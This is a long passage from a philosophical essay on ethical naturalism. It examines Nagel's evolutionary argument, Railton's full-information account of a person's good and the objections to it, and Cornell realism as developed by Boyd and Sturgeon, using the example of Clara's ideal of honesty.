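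Nagel concludes that if natural selection also explained our capacity to judge what is good, we would have no reason to regard those judgments as discoveries. Sharon Street accepts this conditional and gives up realism about value. Nagel keeps realism and infers that the Darwinian account is incomplete. He suggests that nature may contain teleological laws, which favour the appearance of creatures for whom things can go well or badly. These laws would involve no designer, and natural selection would still explain most of the details, but life would exist partly because value requires it. He does not call this a tendency toward the good, since the history of life contains so much pain, and he offers the idea "without positive conviction".

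A reviewer in Inference complained that the book engages little with Darwinism in concrete terms. Reductive naturalists have a different reason to resist the argument. Nagel defends a non-naturalist realism, on which basic truths about value do not depend on facts of any other kind. This is why badness seems to have no effects in the evolutionary story. If badness is the same property as painfulness, it has all the effects that painfulness has, and animals have been avoiding it for millions of years.

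This reply addresses the aversion to pain but not the thought that pain is bad. It does even less to address Clara's ideal, by which she should not mislead even a stranger who would never find out.

In an earlier chapter, Nagel himself sketches how evolution might have led to thoughts like hers. He supposes that early humans had desires and aversions, along with a useful all-purpose ability to generalise from experience and remove inconsistencies from their beliefs. A person who thought her own suffering was bad could then conclude that the suffering of others was bad too, and her motives might change as a result. Language would let people share such conclusions and correct them. He calls the story very far-fetched, though no more so than much evolutionary speculation.

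Nagel's deeper worry is about justification. We can trust our eyesight partly because evolution explains its reliability, but we cannot step back and check our reasoning in the same way, because checking it requires reasoning. Someone who asks whether revenge is ever justified or is just a natural urge relies on a capacity that she does not regard as another urge. Nagel admits that this argument is less conclusive for value than for logic. He thinks one can coherently regard moral deliberation as only a sophisticated way of working out what one really wants, though he finds this impossible to believe.

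### What does a naturalist have to explain?

Someone who asks a naturalist to explain Clara's ideal might want to know what caused her to have it, how it could be correct, or why she should heed it.

A causal history would explain how humans came to have ideals and how Clara came to have this one. Anyone who thinks the world is entirely natural must believe there is such a history, but they don't need to know it to say what goodness is. Opponents of naturalism need one as well, since Clara has her ideal whichever theory of goodness is true.

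Nagel thinks that a good explanation must show why an event *of that type* was likely, as well as give the history of its causes. Lott illustrates this with Nagel's example of a pocket calculator. If someone enters 3 + 5 and the screen shows 8, the movement of electrons explains why that figure appeared. But to explain why the calculator gave the *right answer*, we must mention the algorithm it follows and the designer who built it to follow that algorithm. Nagel thinks we should likewise explain why creatures who can recognise value appeared, and not just why creatures with certain bodies and brains did.

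A naturalist can accept this standard for Clara's judgments but refuse to apply it to the whole history of life. Explaining the calculator's success requires an algorithm and a designer, but not a universe that tends to produce arithmetic. Lott, who is not arguing for naturalism, also doubts that realism about value leads to teleological laws. For example, Brewer's claims about what we must assume to understand ourselves as agents seem to leave open how agents came to exist.

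A naturalist must explain how Clara could be correct. The naturalist believes that some moral claims are true and that people can discover this by ordinary means, so she needs some process that makes people's judgments responsive to N. Suppose honesty is good because it sustains trust. Clara could learn this from what happens when her friends catch her lying, and she might have revised her ideal if lying had turned out to do no damage. Her being right would then be no more accidental than the calculator's being right. An error theorist doesn't need such an explanation, because she thinks no such judgment is true.

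The request for a reason is harder to assess, because Clara might mean several things by asking why she should bother to be honest. If she is asking whether N counts in favour of being honest, the naturalist needs to answer her, because a property that never had any bearing on what anyone had reason to do would be a poor candidate for goodness. If she wants a reason that would bind her whatever she cared about, many naturalists will say there isn't one. If she accepts that she has a reason but feels no inclination to act on it, we can't expect any theory of what goodness is to give her that inclination.

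Clara's case makes it seem too simple for a naturalist to say that people have reason to do only what would serve their present desires. This view implies that Clara has no reason to be more honest on days when honesty would serve none of her desires. Clara thinks that on those days something is wrong with what she wants.

### Leaving it to the psychologists

Many naturalists will feel that this demand is excessive, because identifying a property does not oblige them to explain every thought people have about it. Chemists discovered that water is H2O without explaining why pilgrims bathe in rivers to purify themselves. A hedonist can likewise say that pleasure was good before any creature had ideals, and leave psychologists to explain the ideals.

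This is a good reply to anyone who treats a gap in our understanding of human beings as a refutation of a theory of goodness. But it fails when the naturalist needs facts about people's thought to support the identity. Chemists could collect and analyse samples of water without knowing anything about pilgrims, whereas we can collect samples of goodness only by starting from things that people judge to be good. If a naturalist says that N is the property that guides deliberation, or the one that regulates how people use the word "good", she has made a claim about thought and must show that it is true.

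Suppose a naturalist identifies goodness with pleasure, but Clara would admire honesty however little pleasure it brought anyone. Clara may be wrong about what is good. Or she may be thinking of something other than pleasure when she calls honesty good, which would cast doubt on the proposed identity. The naturalist can't decide between these possibilities without some account of how Clara's thoughts about goodness connect with pleasure.

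A naturalist also cannot give this reply if her definition of N mentions the kind of thinking that needs explaining. Suppose she says that what is good for Clara is whatever Clara would want herself to want if Clara knew all the facts. This definition relies on Clara's ability to assess her own desires. The naturalist must then explain what assessing them involves, without assuming that Clara already has the idea of something being good.

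## Railton's account of value as informed interest

Peter Railton is the best-known defender of the idea that what is good for a person is whatever they would want themselves to want if they knew all the facts. He developed it some thirty years before his exchange with Parfit. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) proposes definitions of "good for someone" and "right" in natural terms, then argues that facts of the kind he has defined help explain how people and societies behave. He does not claim to prove that there are moral facts, and he expects readers who find the explanations unpersuasive to reject the definitions too.

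Railton begins with what is good for a particular person, and leaves right and wrong until later. In *Facts and values*, first published in 1986, Railton (2003) calls what is good for a person generic or non-moral goodness. People usually have it in mind when they disagree about which kinds of life are good to lead, and even a complete sceptic about morality can believe in it. In *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*, Railton (1989) gives the example of a man who has had fewer wild swings of enthusiasm and disappointment since he got a clearer idea of what was good for him. We ordinarily explain behaviour in this way, and the explanation seems capable of being true or false.

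### Independence and feedback

Railton thinks that realists about values should argue as realists about physical objects do, by showing that the things they believe in help to explain our experience. To do this, a realm of facts must meet two conditions, *independence* and *feedback*. Independence requires that the facts are what they are whether or not anyone believes in them, or even has good reason to. Feedback requires that we can interact with the facts, and that doing so shapes what we perceive, think and do. A shut door meets both conditions, since it is shut even if a man is sure that it is open, and he will change his mind when he walks into it.

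If value were not independent of people's opinions about it, those opinions could explain everything that value was meant to explain, and an error theorist already accepts that people have them. Feedback is also needed, because nobody could learn about value from experience without it.

Facts about value can depend on minds and still be independent of what anyone believes about them. Goodness, as Railton understands it, exists only because people do, and what is good for someone depends partly on what she is like and what she has chosen in the past. The same is true of her income, which she can't raise by believing that it is higher.

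### From what Lonnie wants to what is good for him

Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better.

Railton calls Lonnie's wants, conscious or not, his *subjective interests*, and compares them to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, the person and the circumstances. Similar facts about Lonnie, milk and his situation explain why milk attracts him. Railton calls these facts the *reduction basis* of the taste or the want.

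Lonnie would not want the milk if he knew what it would do, so it would be a mistake to identify his good with what he wants. Most philosophers who base a person's good on her desires make some allowance for such ignorance. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

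Railton's remedy is to imagine Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows himself and his surroundings completely and vividly, and never errs in choosing means to his ends. For any person A, Railton calls this improved version A+. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. We don't ask what A+ wants for himself, because his situation is so different from A's. For example, A+ already knows everything and so has no wish to learn more, but he might well want A to want to learn.

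Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, what each drink would do to him and how unpleasant he would find the clear ones. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to act as if he did. The facts about Lonnie and his circumstances that lead Lonnie-Plus to this view are again a reduction basis. They include Lonnie's present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. Railton says that these facts, and not the wishes of Lonnie-Plus, make it true that Lonnie has an *objective interest* in drinking clear liquids. He then defines goodness for a person:

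A thing is non-morally good for A exactly when it would serve one of A's objective interests.

Something is *intrinsically* good for A if it is in A's objective interest without reference to any of A's other objective interests. Drinking water is presumably not intrinsically good for Lonnie, but feeling well might be. Different people can have different intrinsic interests, and Railton accepts that a few people might be so constituted that they need something cruel or repulsive to flourish. He would rather call such a thing morally bad than deny that it could be good for them.

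Under this definition, Clara may still have an interest in being honest on days when honesty serves none of her present desires, because she would want herself to want it if she could see what her lies were doing to her friendships. Something can therefore be wrong with what she wants. Railton can say this without assuming that Clara-Plus has the idea of something being good, since Clara-Plus needs only knowledge, the ability to choose effective means, and desires about what Clara should want. It is harder to say whether Clara should care about what Clara-Plus wants.

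### Why Tad recovers

Tad is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Both men did what they wanted, but Tad perks up while Lonnie, who drank the milk, remains listless. Railton explains the difference by how well their wants fitted their interests. Tad's fitted better, whether through luck or because he knew how to treat dehydration. Tad's *belief* that his wants fitted his interests would not be enough to explain the difference, since Lonnie could have believed the same and would have felt no better.

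One objection is that Tad recovered because he drank water when he was dehydrated, which leaves nothing for his interests to explain. Railton replies that chemists use valence (roughly, how many bonds an atom can form) to explain how elements combine, even though physicists can explain valence by the structure of atoms. He is right that a successful reduction doesn't stop the reduced property from explaining things, but valence is useful because it lets chemists make precise generalisations about many elements. Objective interests would need to support similar generalisations about drinks, careers and marriages.

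Railton offers some predictions. Other things being equal, people should judge their own interests better than third parties do, and they should improve with experience. People with similar characteristics should tend to have similar values, and they should agree most about the things in which human beings are most alike. He says he is in no position to declare these predictions correct, though they fit what many people believe. Even if they are correct, they provide little support for his definition over others. A hedonist would make most of the same predictions, since people also learn from experience what gives them pleasure.

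### How experience reshapes what people want

After Lonnie drinks the milk, he feels much worse. Still craving something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up and buys a bottle, then several more. By morning he feels much better. The next time he is ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or something like it, perhaps without knowing why. Over several trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill and to dislike the thought of milk.

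Railton calls this the *wants/interests mechanism*. People act on their wants, feel better or worse as a result, and tend to keep the wants that turn out well. The mechanism provides the feedback that a realist about value needs, because Lonnie's interest in clear liquids helps explain why he came to want them. It can also operate on less basic interests. A student who thinks he is cut out for mathematics may take courses in mathematics and philosophy and find that he prefers philosophy, which suits him better.

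Railton's main argument for the mechanism is evolutionary. Wants guide human behaviour more than instincts do, so the species would probably not have lasted if people were no more likely to feel satisfied when they met their essential needs than when they didn't. Railton says the argument has the same "breezy plausibility" as the argument that human eyes should be able to detect predators. It supports some tendency for wants to follow interests, but not a reliable one. Many people never discover some of their most basic interests. Cultures can pass on what earlier generations learned, but they can also teach people to want things that are bad for them.

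The mechanism explains only part of how people form ideals. If Clara's friends caught her lying and stopped confiding in her, she might enjoy lying less and so want to do it less. But this would only make her like Lonnie, who changes his taste in drinks without judging that one drink is better for him than another. Clara keeps her ideal even on days when the lies work and she wants to tell them, and she counts each lie as a failure. Feeling better or worse can strengthen or weaken a want, but that is not enough to make the want a standard for judging other wants.

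Railton does mention more reflective kinds of learning. He says that people can theorise about their interests over many lifetimes, and that someone who chose a course of study as a means to an end may come to reconsider the end. These are closer to what Clara does, but he takes for granted that people can theorise and reconsider. His mechanism better explains why people's ideals might come to fit their interests than how people came to have ideals at all.

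### Rightness and everyone's interests

Clara thinks she shouldn't mislead even a stranger who would never find out. Such honesty may not benefit her, so it may not be good for her in Railton's sense. To explain how it could still be right, Railton turns from what is rational for one person to what is rational from a *social point of view*.

Railton observes that people making moral judgments consider the interests of everyone affected and do not simply favour the strongest. So he asks what it would be rational to approve of if all those interests counted equally and one had full and vivid information. An act or practice is right to the degree that it comes close to this standard. Because the standard assumes full information, the interests that count are objective ones. The stranger's interest in the truth counts as much as Clara's interest in avoiding embarrassment, so the lie can be wrong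 even if it does Clara no harm.

The resulting theory resembles utilitarianism in that people should maximise a total, but Railton does not assume that the total is one of happiness. He needs a way to compare different people's interests. Suppose we must choose between satisfying one of Anna's interests and one of Ben's. Railton assumes that fully informed people would largely agree on whether it would matter more to them to be Anna with her interest satisfied or Ben with his. He admits that this is a rather strong assumption.

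Facts about what ought to be the case can explain what actually happens, though it may seem that they can't. Railton gives the example of a roof that collapsed under snow because its rafters were two inches by six and ought to have been two by eight. This explanation works because "ought" refers to a standard that a roof must meet to stay up, and snow brings down roofs that don't meet it.

He thinks social discontent can work in a similar way. When an arrangement neglects a group's interests, the group has a potential for unrest. Its members may not act on it, because they are too scattered or frightened, or because their upbringing has kept them from wanting what is in their interest. But if conditions change and they do act, they press the society to take more account of their interests, which brings its practices closer to the social standard. Railton's examples include rebellions against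 feudal estates and movements for the vote and for collective bargaining.

Railton's most useful case is a society that everyone in it believes to be just, though it neglects some people's interests. He expects signs of trouble, such as alienation and low morale, to appear there before anyone changes their mind about its justice. If the trouble does come first, people's moral beliefs cannot explain it, and the trouble may cause them to conclude that the society is unjust.

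Railton sees three broad historical patterns that fit his account. People have extended moral concern beyond the tribe, they have increasingly connected moral principles with human interests, and they have agreed earliest on rules against aggression, theft and promise-breaking, where almost everyone has something to gain. Agreement on slavery, caste and the position of women was slower because the parties' interests and power differed so much. Railton calls his history sketchy, one-sided and simple-minded, and he does not claim that societies always improve. New World plantation slavery, for example, arose late in history and lasted for centuries.

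This history supports Railton's definition of rightness less well than it supports the claim that neglected interests have effects. The pressure comes from groups that can make trouble, whereas the definition counts everyone equally, including children and future generations, who can't organise themselves. Railton recognises the problem and suggests that other people come to include these groups' interests in their own, but says little about how. People also become discontented when they lose unfair advantages. Slaveholders resented abolition, but that did not show it was unjust. To distinguish their discontent from that of the slaves, we must already know whose interests the arrangement failed to count equally. Railton concedes that his evidence is too coarse to distinguish his standard from close rivals, such as one that gives some weight to how benefits are distributed.

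### A reforming definition

Railton calls his definitions of "good" and "right" *reforming*. A reforming definition keeps what is useful in the ordinary idea and gives up the rest, and Railton does not claim to have captured what people already mean by these words. Similarly, when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they were proposing a better way to use the word "fish", not reporting what most people meant by it. Railton connects the idea of a reforming definition with the American philosopher Richard Brandt, who also based a person's good on informed desire.

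This changes what Moore's open question can show. Someone may grant that an act is rational from the social point of view but still ask whether it is right. Railton agrees that this question will always be open, because nobody can prove a definition. He thinks we should judge a definition by how well it serves two purposes. It should let "good" and "right" keep their central role in evaluation, including some connection with what would motivate people who reflect. It should also let the words appear in explanatory theories supported by evidence.

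A critic may object that Railton has changed the subject, because on his account a person can have a moral duty without having any reason to fulfil it. His knave, for example, sees what is just and does not care. Railton discusses a similar charge in *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*, this time against a hedonist who gives up the idea of a "rational command" that binds people whatever they want. The critic says this hedonist is no longer talking about good at all. The hedonist can answer that the idea comes from philosophers and may not be central to what ordinary people mean by "good".

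That answer is more convincing for a person's good than for moral duty. When we tell Lonnie to drink water because it would be good for him, we appeal to things he cares about, or would care about if he knew more. But if we tell someone that she must not cheat, we don't usually withdraw the claim when we learn that cheating would suit her. Railton also keeps the claim, saying that she ought not to cheat even if she has no reason to comply. Those who think that "ought" implies a reason will feel that he has given up too much by separating the two.

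### Could one mind know everything it needs to?

Several critics have argued that A+ is impossible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel thinks that the limits removed by idealisation are fundamental to our ability to value things as we do. In one version of the difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who knew everything could not know what it is like to go through something in ignorance, because what we know affects what our experiences are like. She could not judge the pleasure of a surprise party from the guest's point of view, for instance, if nothing could surprise her.

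*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) raises a related problem about choosing between very different lives. Norlin (1995) explains it in a review of the article. Anyone can compare liquorice ice cream with peach, because trying a flavour does not turn her into a different person. But suppose a woman could either devote herself to the feelings of others or become thoroughly insensitive to them. She would already need to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. Her advisor would have to appreciate both, and would need to change so completely between them that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer one to the other.

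Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, and points out that her argument does not affect theories that ask what a person would want if she knew everything *she* was capable of knowing. Restricting the theory in this way is natural, but it creates a problem for Railton. Lonnie's interests are meant to explain why he gets worse when he drinks the wrong thing, even if he is incapable of understanding the relevant facts about digestion.

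Railton himself suggests dispensing with A+. We often know how someone's wants would change if she learned one more fact, and a large change in belief can consist of many small ones. If the order of the changes makes no difference, we can work out what she would want after all of them. With a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, we could do this without imagining a fully informed person at all. Railton calls the condition about order a big "if". Rosati's example suggests that the order will sometimes matter, since a woman who began by learning what sympathy is like might judge the insensitive life differently from one who began by living it. In such cases there may be no fact about which life is better for her. That would limit Railton's theory without refuting it, because the theory could still give definite answers about dehydration.

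### Why should Clara listen to Clara-Plus?

Even if A+ is possible, A may have no reason to care what A+ wants. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) acknowledges why philosophers connect a person's good with her motivations, since it would otherwise be hard to see why she should care about her good. But an omniscient version of her might be too strange to provide that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia, discussing Loeb, notes that knowing everything might leave someone suicidally depressed, or neurotic about all the dangers in the world, and that it is unclear why such a person's advice should have anything to do with the actual person's well-being.

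Part of the answer is that Railton asks what the depressed A+ would want if he were in A's position, not what A+ wants for himself. But Railton admits that A+ might be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside. He treats this as a problem of measurement, much as asking people about their preferences can change those preferences, and says we need a theory of how idealisation disturbs what we are trying to measure. The comparison works only if A's interests exist before A+ gives any advice.

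Rosati objects that a person may not share her advisor's concerns. To understand how much it hurts people to hear about their faults, the advisor must be able to feel for them. A woman who lacks that ability may not care what her advisor wants, much as an imaginary chocolate-lover's enjoyment of a chocolate pie gives someone who hates chocolate no reason to order one. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted.

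According to Railton, a man who wonders whether something he wants would really be good for him usually does so because he suspects that he knows too little or has not thought clearly. Railton predicts that if the man became vividly convinced that he would want himself not to want it if he were fully informed, he would presumably feel that this counted against acting on the desire. Railton allows that this may be "merely psychological", but says that naturalistic theories of value start from such facts. The prediction is plausible for people like Lonnie, whose advisors share most of their concerns and know more. It is less plausible for Rosati's unsympathetic woman, who might see her advisor's concern for others as a weakness.

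In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Shemmer further restricts the advisor by arguing that A+ cannot want A to want something that it would be irrational for A to want. A must have a rational way to acquire the desire, so what A+ can reasonably want for A depends on what information A+ could reliably convey to him. This would bring the advice closer to what A could accept, but also make A's good depend on what someone could get him to believe.

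Rosati's worry extends to ideals like Clara's. She argues that theories of this kind identify a person with her present motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count among her motivations, so the advisor would consider them. This seems right about Clara, who is already trying to be more honest. But if Clara-Plus recommends honesty because it is already Clara's ideal, the recommendation can't explain what made it a good ideal to adopt. Railton would have to appeal to other facts, such as the effect of her lies on her friendships.

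### Does the advice follow from the interest?

A sensible advisor recommends something because it is in a person's interest, so it seems backwards to say that it is in her interest because an advisor would recommend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Olle Risberg for a recent version of this objection.

Railton had anticipated it in a footnote to *Moral Realism*. Suppose that someone who knew all the relevant physics would be one-fifth confident that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The laws of physics and the state of the sample, not her confidence, make the probability one-fifth, and they also explain why her confidence is right. In the same way, Lonnie's interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink water, not the other way round.

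This gets the order right, but it doesn't explain what makes certain facts about Lonnie count as his good, if the advice doesn't. Physicists can calculate the probability of decay without asking what an ideally informed person would believe. Railton has not given a comparable way to pick out someone's interests without mentioning what A+ would want. He could reply that the wishes of A+ only help us identify the facts, as the taste of sweetness helps us identify a property of sugar. Sugar has its chemical structure whether or not anyone tastes it, but this reply would still not explain why the facts A+ identifies amount to a person's *good*.

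Perhaps they do so because they affect how satisfied she is with her life, as in the stories of Lonnie and Tad. That would give interests a role apart from the advice. But if satisfaction is what makes something good for a person, Railton's theory is much closer to hedonism than he intends, and A+ is no longer essential to it.

### David and the music festival

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's examples seem easy because almost everyone wants to be healthy. Zhuang's own example is David, who is also miserable abroad. David wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang supposes that listening to music is intrinsically good for David, though not for everyone, and asks how we can tell that David-Plus, the fully informed version of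 David, would want him to go to the festival.

Zhuang thinks each possible answer fails. If we can tell only because we already know that music is good for David, the account is circular. If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, so it isn't independent in the way a realist needs. The account would then also leave out people who have never heard music but would love it. If we can tell because David *would* love music once fully informed, this gives the actual David no reason to go, since he may feel nothing for music now.

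Railton has good replies to the first two parts of this argument. His definition concerns what makes something good for David, and it could be true even if nobody else could find out what David-Plus would want. Independence rules out facts that depend on what people think about them, but not facts about what someone enjoys, so David's love of music can be as objective as his income. Since the reduction basis includes a person's ability to acquire new tastes, music can be good for someone who has never heard any.

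The last part is harder to answer. If David would sit through the festival bored, David-Plus knows this and won't want him to go for the sake of the music. But suppose David would come to love music only after a dozen concerts. Railton can say that the concerts are good for him, and can predict that he would feel some pull toward them if he became convinced of this. Lonnie wants to feel better, so Railton can also say that water is a means to something Lonnie already wants. David has no existing desire that the music would serve, so its claim on him rests entirely on the prediction that he would feel this pull.

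Zhuang allows that Railton's theory might be repaired, either by finding another way to know what the informed self would want or by explaining intrinsic interests in other natural terms, but he concludes that the present version does not connect the natural facts with normative force. For intrinsic interests, Railton makes this connection through the psychological claim that people who became vividly convinced of what their informed selves wanted for them would tend to care. Railton supports this claim by appealing to familiar experience, and psychologists could test it.

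## Cornell realism on moral properties, explanations and words

Railton tries to define what is good for a person in non-moral terms. The Cornell realists, who developed their view at about the same time, think that a moral realist needs no such definition. Their name comes from Cornell University, where most of the view's main early defenders, including Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon, studied or worked (Brogaard and Slote 2022, *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*).

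Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, models the view on realism about science. Scientific realists believe that atoms exist whatever anyone thinks about them, and that scientists' methods tend to bring their beliefs closer to the truth. Boyd makes the same two claims about moral goodness. He aims only to show that if scientific realism is a respectable position, controversial but not incredible, then moral realism can be one too, without trying to prove the two claims.

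### Health as a model

Chemists can define water by a formula that fits all water and nothing else, but doctors have no such formula for health. A healthy person typically sleeps well, resists infection, has a good appetite and moves without pain, but someone can lack one of these traits and still be healthy. The traits tend to occur together because each helps to sustain the others, and because organs such as the heart sustain all of them.

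Boyd calls a kind like this a *homeostatic property cluster*, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its condition steady. Such a kind meets the following conditions.

1. Several properties occur together in a large number of cases.
2. This is not a statistical accident. Some of the properties favour the presence of the others, or underlying mechanisms maintain them, or both.
3. Their occurring together has important effects, so people who classify things by the cluster can explain and predict more.
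4. People have a word that they apply to things with most of the cluster.
5. The cluster, with some or all of its mechanisms, defines the kind. Only investigation can show which properties and mechanisms belong to it.

Some things will have only some of the properties in a kind's cluster, and Boyd thinks that even a complete science would not always settle whether they belong to the kind. Suppose researchers comparing two treatments must rank two patients, each of whom is better off than the other in some respects. If medicine has no answer, the researchers will adopt a ranking rule that does not favour either treatment. Boyd takes their choice of a neutral rule as a sign that the rule is artificial. A real kind is supposed to favour some generalisations over others, because its members behave alike.

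Boyd's other main example is biological species. Not every member of a species has all of its typical features, but interbreeding helps to keep those features together. Darwin's theory implies that intermediate populations exist while one species is turning into another, so drawing a sharp line through them would obscure how species arise. Boyd later added that the defining cluster can change over time, as a species does, and remain the same cluster.

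### The human goods and what holds them together

Boyd thinks "good" works like "healthy". He takes human goods to be the things that satisfy important human needs. Some needs are physical or medical. Others are psychological or social, and he says these probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, intellectual and artistic appreciation and expression, and physical recreation. Which needs people have is an empirical question, and he expects it to be hard.

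He claims that in a wide range of circumstances these goods cluster together. In moderation they support one another, as when people who work together become friends and friends find it easier to work together. Other mechanisms help unify them, probably including attitudes of mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, rituals, customs, rules of courtesy, and ready access to education and information. This cluster of goods and mechanisms defines moral goodness. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it helps bring about the goods or sustain the mechanisms.

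Boyd calls this theory *homeostatic consequentialism*. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and Boyd, unlike a hedonist, thinks that several different things make results good. He compares moral choice to designing a car. Economy, performance, comfort and durability conflict if an engineer takes any of them to extremes, but she can combine them in moderation, and better technology lets her have more of each. The cluster is also social. Boyd claims both that Clara's friendships help to meet her other needs and that meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's.

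That claim could easily be false. Boyd says that people discovered how much they needed art in societies where some classes had the leisure to produce and enjoy it, and in many of those societies that leisure depended on other people's labour. He can answer that such societies lacked equality, which is one of the mechanisms. But if he could blame every conflict between goods on a missing mechanism, no evidence could count against his claim.

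Boyd describes what he considers the most plausible way for moral realism to turn out false. Human nature might allow two or more stable ways of life, each of which neglects goods that another provides, with no possible arrangement that combines their advantages. Each way of life would also shape its members to feel most strongly the needs it served best. Boyd admits that his defence of moral realism depends on optimism about human beings, and he suspects that any good defence of moral naturalism would too.

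### What "non-reductive" changes

Boyd believes that goodness is probably a physical property, since people and societies consist of physical things and get all their causal powers from them. Like Sturgeon, he denies that it must therefore be definable in non-moral terms. Oliveira and Perrine, in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, compare goodness to being in pain. Whether someone is in pain depends on her nervous system, but too many different states could amount to pain for anyone to list. Similarly, goodness could take endlessly many forms. Jackson may be right that an endless description of them exists in principle, but no one could use it in place of the word "good".

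The normativity challenge often starts from a proposed definition. Parfit's triviality objection, for example, depends on the naturalist claiming that being what we ought to do is the same property as maximising happiness. The objection doesn't apply to a Cornell realist who says only that goodness is goodness. A critic also can't complain that the naturalist's description leaves out what is normative about goodness, since the naturalist never offered the description as a replacement.

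This protects the Cornell realists from arguments about definitions, but it does not explain why goodness should bear on what anyone does. Parfit objected to treating normative facts as natural facts, whatever words we use for them. Someone who accepts everything Boyd says about what goodness involves can still ask why contributing to the cluster counts in favour of an action.

Boyd's answer is psychological. Sympathy, or imagining oneself in another's position, is how people usually find out how others are faring, and it also makes them care. Someone unmoved by moral facts will therefore tend to be bad at detecting them, which explains why moral indifference looks like a kind of blindness. But Boyd allows that some sociopaths and con artists may detect other people's needs by using a theory instead of sympathy, and that a non-human thinker might understand the facts about goodness and have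 no reason to act on them. Brink also accepts that someone could recognise moral facts and remain indifferent. For the Cornell realists, then, it is a fact about normal human beings that goodness gives them reasons.

### Do moral facts explain anything?

Without a definition of goodness, the Cornell realists need another reason to believe that it exists and is natural. Their reason is that moral facts help to explain what happens. Gilbert Harman had denied this in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), using two examples, both given in a Harvard University course handout (2022). In one, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks that a proton made it. In the other, you turn a corner, see some young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight, and think that this is wrong.

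We assume that there really was a proton in order to explain the physicist's thought, but according to Harman, we need only assume something about your psychology or moral sensibility to explain yours. You would have had the same thought whether or not wrongness existed.

Sturgeon replied with a test, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, that fact would still have obtained if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, then asks what would have happened if they had been different.

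His best-known example is Hitler, whose moral depravity seems to explain both the Holocaust and our opinion of him. Without it, he would never have ordered the murder of the Jews, and nobody would now call him depraved. Moral facts cannot vary unless non-moral facts vary too, so a Hitler who was not depraved would have lacked the real Hitler's racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement, and would have acted differently. Similarly, if slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been torturing the cat, and you would not have condemned them.

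Some moral judgments fail this test. A man who hates children and assumes they are always misbehaving would have condemned them whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of their act does not explain his judgment.

Harman may instead have been asking whether we would still have thought Hitler depraved if his psychology and actions had been exactly as they were but he had somehow not been depraved. Sturgeon agrees that we would. But this supposition requires our basic moral assumptions to be wildly mistaken, and he points out that if the physicist's theories were wildly mistaken and the trail did not indicate a proton, she too would still have thought she saw one. So moral facts and protons both pass the test if we may rely on our background beliefs, and both fail otherwise.

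This is a good answer to the charge that ethics is specially defective, but the test is too easy to pass to show that moral facts explain anything. Suppose depravity were a non-natural property that always accompanied traits like Hitler's and had no effects. It would still be true that without depravity he would not have given his orders, because he could not have lacked it without also lacking those traits. In 1986 Harman made the related point that Sturgeon must also explain *why* our judgments depend on the moral facts. According to Oliveira and Perrine, Sturgeon answered that depravity gets its causal powers from the psychological facts on which it depends, as pain gets its powers from the nervous system. A naturalist can say this, but someone who doubts that depravity is a natural property has no reason to agree.

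One might also drop the word "depraved" and cite the traits directly. Cornell realists reply that we would then miss what different cases have in common. They say that we can predict how a depraved person will behave in a situation unlike any we have seen, just as we can predict that a runner in pain will stop without knowing anything about her nerves. The comparison seems weak, because depravity includes cruelty, greed and fanaticism, which lead people to do quite different things. To predict what a depraved man would do next, we would want to know which of these traits he had.

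Even good moral explanations may not favour realism. Sinclair argues that expressivists can also say that the Russian Revolution of 1917 resulted from the injustices that the working classes suffered. He treats such explanations as *programme explanations*, in which a property ensures that some cause or other was present without being that cause. We give an explanation of this kind when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. If he is right, we can't use moral explanations to decide between expressivists and their rivals.

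### From explanation to natural fact

Oliveira and Perrine attack a different step. They grant that moral properties play a part in legitimate and valuable explanations, but deny that this makes the properties natural. A naturalist trusts *scientific* explanations to reveal what exists, and Oliveira and Perrine think these earn that trust in ways that everyday explanations don't. Scientists check each other's explanations by reliable methods and aim for precision and consistency, even when this makes the explanations harder to understand. Nobody has put the claim that Hitler acted from depravity through this process. Pain is different because biologists and psychologists appeal to it in their explanations.

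Oliveira and Perrine also offer two reasons to think that moral properties are not natural. First, our beliefs about natural properties usually change because of scientific discoveries, as when experiments on combustion led chemists to discover oxygen. But the campaigns against slavery, for civil rights and against industrial farming did not, they say, originate in the work of scientists. Second, scientific claims have testable consequences. Oliveira and Perrine ask what experiment could test whether it is wrong to torture animals for fun.

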